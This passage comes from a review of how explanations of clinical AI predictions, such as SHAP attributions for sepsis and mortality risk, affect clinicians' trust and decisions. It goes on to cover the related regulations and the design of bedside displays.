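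| "It increased my understanding of the model" | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| "I understood the explanation" | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Number of variables ranked differently afterwards | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

Attributions scored highest on every measure, but mostly by around 0.2 points. When participants rated each type in general at the end of the survey, the differences in trust and understanding were no longer statistically significant. Their written comments favored attributions more clearly, with 15 of the 24 comments on attributions positive and 15 of the 23 on counterfactuals negative. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to show clinicians how the prediction would change with different readings, but these counterfactuals replaced the entire histories of three to five variables at once, which is harder to follow than four predictions for four lactate values.

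Both the attributions and the rules referred to particular times. One bar, for example, marked the oxygen concentration the patient was receiving 25.8 hours after admission. But participants ranked whole variables, so their answers can't show whether the times helped them. Most participants wanted less detail. For attributions, 30 of 39 preferred to see only the few most important variables, and for rules, 32 of 38 preferred a short list of conditions.

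Brown and colleagues subtracted the average attribution from each value and divided the result by the standard deviation, which gave the oxygen reading a score of 4.5. The bars therefore did not show shares of the risk, because these scores no longer add up to a difference between two predictions. If the average is positive, a reading that raised the risk slightly can even get a negative score.

Physicians' average rating of how important explanations are rose from 1.50 before the survey to 1.89 after it, while the nurses' average stayed at 1.0. Brown and colleagues suspect that nurses more often follow fixed protocols, which an explanation is unlikely to change.

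All three kinds of explanation increased trust in the model. That was reasonable in these five cases, since an expert had checked that the patients looked high-risk. The survey included no wrong predictions, so we don't know whether the explanations would have increased trust just as much when the model was wrong.

Clinicians may also like an explanation because it matches what they already believe. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026) reports interviews with cardiovascular staff, many of whom felt that SHAP explanations matched their clinical experience. One said of the top-ranked blood test, "That matches what I would have guessed at first glance." Another admitted they did not know what a SHAP value is. Such agreement is evidence that an explanation is plausible, but not that it reflects how the model made its prediction.

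*Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) asked medical students and members of the public to compare SHAP with a simpler method that removes one input at a time. Participants trusted the simpler method more and felt they understood it better, but this seems largely due to their preference for text over charts. A hospital that compares two attribution methods should therefore show both in the same format.

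In *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values* (2026), 30 clinicians, half of them nurses, each completed eight structured assessments of SHAP values for a sepsis test. The study concluded that the values made the test easier to interpret. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (2023), however, found that successful use of a model depends more on its clinical performance and on the staff's initial attitudes and biases than on how the software explains its predictions.

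### Experiments on decisions

The largest experiment on whether explanations protect clinicians from a bad model used images, not time series. In *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked US hospital clinicians to diagnose pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease from nine short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. The Hospitalist reports that the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see them without. The explanations highlighted regions of the chest X-ray. Some predictions came from a standard model and others from a systematically biased one.

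| Change in diagnostic accuracy (percentage points) | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The explanations recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased model, and a difference that small could be due to chance. The result may not apply to attributions for measurements, because a doctor can check a specific claim such as "lactate 3 at 12:00" but has to guess what the model detected in a highlighted patch of lung.

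Other imaging research shows a similarly small benefit. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* (2026), a systematic review, rated only 16% of its studies as having a low risk of bias. In one of the reviewed studies, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant.

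Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, used data much closer to hospital time series. Their AI system, trained on 17,083 intensive care patients in MIMIC-III, recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis. Eighty-six intensive care doctors each prescribed both treatments for 16 patients. For each patient, the doctor saw either the patient's data alone or the data with one of three additions: the doses other doctors had chosen, the AI's doses, or the AI's doses with a simple display of which variables mattered most.

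In one experiment, an AI's recommendation shifted doctors' fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 ml per hour from what they prescribed using the patient's data alone. With an explanation added, the shift was 85 ml per hour. The shift in vasopressor dose was the same with and without the explanation. The explanation therefore had no measurable effect beyond that of the recommendation. Some doctors said the variables it listed did not seem physiologically plausible. No agreed correct dose exists for these patients, so the experiment measured how far the advice influenced doctors, but not whether it improved their prescriptions.

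Doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations at about 2 out of 5 on average, and these ratings did not correlate with how closely the doctors followed the explained advice. This weakens the evidence from surveys like the one by Brown and colleagues, in which participants reported their own trust and understanding.

Nagendran and colleagues also describe two earlier experiments. In one, on a tool for choosing psychiatric medication, explanations did not prevent deliberately poor recommendations from misleading clinicians. In the other, a non-medical experiment, people followed advice more closely when it came with an explanation, whether the explanation was good or poor. If clinicians respond in the same way, a hospital gains little at the bedside from choosing the more faithful of two attribution methods.

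*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) found that clinicians followed the AI's advice more when it came with an explanation. It tested 63 clinicians with the AI's result alone, the result with SHAP values, and the result with SHAP values plus a written clinical interpretation. It measured the weight of advice, which is 0 if clinicians keep their original decision and 1 if they adopt the AI's. Among senior doctors, this rose from 0.34 with the result alone to 0.57 with SHAP and 0.73 with SHAP plus the text. Among residents, it rose from 0.51 to 0.59 and 0.73. The study didn't test the text without SHAP values, so it can't show whether text alone would work better than SHAP alone.

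Accepting advice improves a decision only if the advice is good. Suppose a doctor plans to give 2 units of blood and the AI recommends 6. If an explanation raises the weight she gives the recommendation from 0.34 to 0.73, she would settle on about 4.9 units instead of 3.4. That helps if the patient needs 6 units, but moves her further from the right amount if the patient needs 2.

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) has the same gap. Explanations improved accuracy, but all the advice in the study was correct, so the best strategy was to follow it.

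Orlowska's thesis, on a model that predicts whether Covid-19 patients need a hospital bed, included both correct and wrong predictions. Only half of the explained predictions were correct, but clinicians followed 86% of all those they saw. Even if they followed every correct prediction, they must have followed at least 72% of the wrong ones. However, the thesis compared two kinds of explanation, so it can't show whether the same clinicians would have caught more errors with no explanation. It also probably had few participants, since *Which explanations do clinicians prefer* (2025), from the same project, had ten.

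Researchers have run more realistic tests in simulated intensive care rooms. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024), 19 physicians wore eye-tracking glasses while they examined mannequins representing six patients with sepsis. They then prescribed fluid and vasopressors with AI advice that was sometimes unsafe. The physicians paid more attention to unsafe advice than to safe advice, but they did not look appreciably more at the explanations when the advice was unsafe. They had evidently noticed that something was wrong but did not turn to the explanations to find out what. In a related simulation, reported in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), physicians changed their prescriptions in 105 of 228 trials after seeing the AI's suggestion.

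Doctors can make good decisions even when an AI system advises them poorly. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, first tested an AI system on the records of 6,928 patients. Its recommendations were better overall than the original doctors' decisions, but significantly worse in complex cases. The team then gave 228 US critical care physicians six complex decisions, with one of three types of advice. Those who saw a simple recommendation chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the recommendation.

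Less prescriptive advice, which left more of the reasoning to the physician, led to the best treatment in only 42.9% of decisions. Sivaraman and colleagues think a plain recommendation, even a weak one, prompted physicians to reconsider their own assessment. The experiment was about the form of the advice, so it is only indirect evidence about attributions. But it counts against the assumption that physicians need a model's reasons to reject its advice.

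None of these experiments tested whether explaining a rise in risk helps staff separate true alerts from false ones, which is what a hospital would most like to know. A hospital could test this by randomly showing or hiding the explanation. It would have to record both how often staff dismiss false alerts and how often they act on true ones, because an explanation that made every alert less convincing would improve the first figure but worsen the second. To detect an increase from 40% to 50% in the share of false alerts that staff dismiss, the trial would need about 385 false alerts in each group, and more if a few doctors handled most of them.

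### The dispute over explaining single predictions

In 2021 Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam called it a "false hope" that current explanation methods could justify a model's prediction for an individual patient. They pointed out that people have to decide for themselves what an explanation means. A clinician who expects the model to be right can find support for its prediction in almost any list of abnormal values. Ghassemi and her colleagues recommended thorough validation instead, both at the hospital that built the model and elsewhere, and warned against requiring explanations for clinical use. They still thought explanations could help developers find a model's faults.

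In a 2025 reply, Giovanni Cinà and colleagues defended explanations in healthcare. They accepted that current methods can be unreliable, but argued that validation alone can't prevent people from losing control over the systems they use. They still see explanations as central to how clinicians and AI systems work together.

Part of the disagreement is about which errors a clinician can catch. Suppose the patient with a lactate of 3 has a heart rate of 80, but a loose sensor records 120. The model predicts a risk of 73% instead of 12%. An attribution points to the heart rate, so the doctor takes the patient's pulse and dismisses the alert. Validation could not have caught the faulty sensor, because it measures how often the model is right across many patients.

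Now suppose that the sensor works, but the model exaggerates the combined effect of lactate and heart rate, and only 30% of such patients die. The attribution is the same as before. Both readings are correct and look alarming, so the doctor has no reason to doubt the 73%. To find this error, someone has to compare the model's predictions with the outcomes of many patients.

The biased model in the trial by Jabbour and colleagues had the second kind of fault, and explanations did little to help clinicians notice it. On that kind of error, the evidence supports Ghassemi and her co-authors. The case for explanations is stronger for errors in the record, where an attribution can point the doctor to a reading that she can check in a minute. This benefit is plausible but still needs to be tested in a trial. In either case, a hospital can't substitute explanations for validation.

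### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act places the main duty on the provider, usually the company that makes the system, for the benefit of the deployer, such as the hospital that uses it. Its requirements for medical devices apply from August 2028. Providers of high-risk systems must supply instructions for use that, where applicable, cover the system's ability to explain its output and the information users need to interpret that output. Günther and colleagues expect technical standards to guide how providers comply, but European standards bodies are still developing them.

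The Act does not require a particular attribution method or an attribution for every alert. It gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that affect them, but this right covers only a list of stand-alone uses, not AI that is high-risk solely because it is part of a regulated product.

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that health professionals can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. This doesn't create a general duty to display attributions. Software that doesn't qualify for the exemption may need authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration. The sepsis test with SHAP values has this authorisation.

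A list of influential readings may not be enough for a doctor to review a prediction independently. If a screen shows "heart rate, lactate" beside a risk of 73%, she can check both readings, but not how a neural network turned them into 73%.

### What a display should show

An attribution is easier to judge next to the measurements it refers to. Lauritsen and colleagues drew a timeline for each of the ten most relevant variables, with a dot for each value and larger dots for more relevant values. Values in the top 5% for the whole patient population were red, and those in the bottom 5% were blue. These colours can fail to show a change that matters for one patient. In the sepsis case Hardt and colleagues described, diastolic pressure fell from 72 to 55 mmHg. The bottom 5% in Lauritsen and colleagues' Danish data began at about 53, so this drop would not have turned the dot fully blue. A display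 should therefore show the patient's own earlier values as well as the normal range. The staff in *Prescribing a dose of transparency* asked for the normal range and a more dynamic view of time series.

The display also has to show the comparison, such as "since 08:00", and the period the predicted risk covers. It should state how far back the model's input data goes, because clinicians ask about this.

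Words such as "raised the risk" show the direction of an effect more clearly than a plus sign. If the screen shows only the top few readings, a final line should give the combined contribution of the rest, so that those few don't seem to account for the entire prediction.

For the patient in the worked example, suppose that the laboratory measured lactate at 06:20 and has not repeated the test. The display at noon could look like this:

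| Risk of death 73%, up from 12% at 08:00 | Earlier | Now | Effect since 08:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate (per minute) | 80 at 08:00 | 120 at 12:00 | Raised the risk |
| Lactate (mmol/L) | 3 at 06:20 | Not repeated | None, but still high |

Another line could show that the model would predict 12% if the lactate were 1, so that no one concludes that lactate no longer matters.

*A qualitative research framework for the design of user-centered displays of explanations* (2020) reports that clinicians in focus groups wanted displays to emphasise information they could act on. An attribution can't recommend a treatment, but it can suggest what to check. In this case, the doctor could confirm the heart rate at the bedside and repeat the lactate test, because the 73% depends on a lactate result more than five hours old. If the laboratory had never measured lactate, the display should show "not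 measured" and the value the software assumed.
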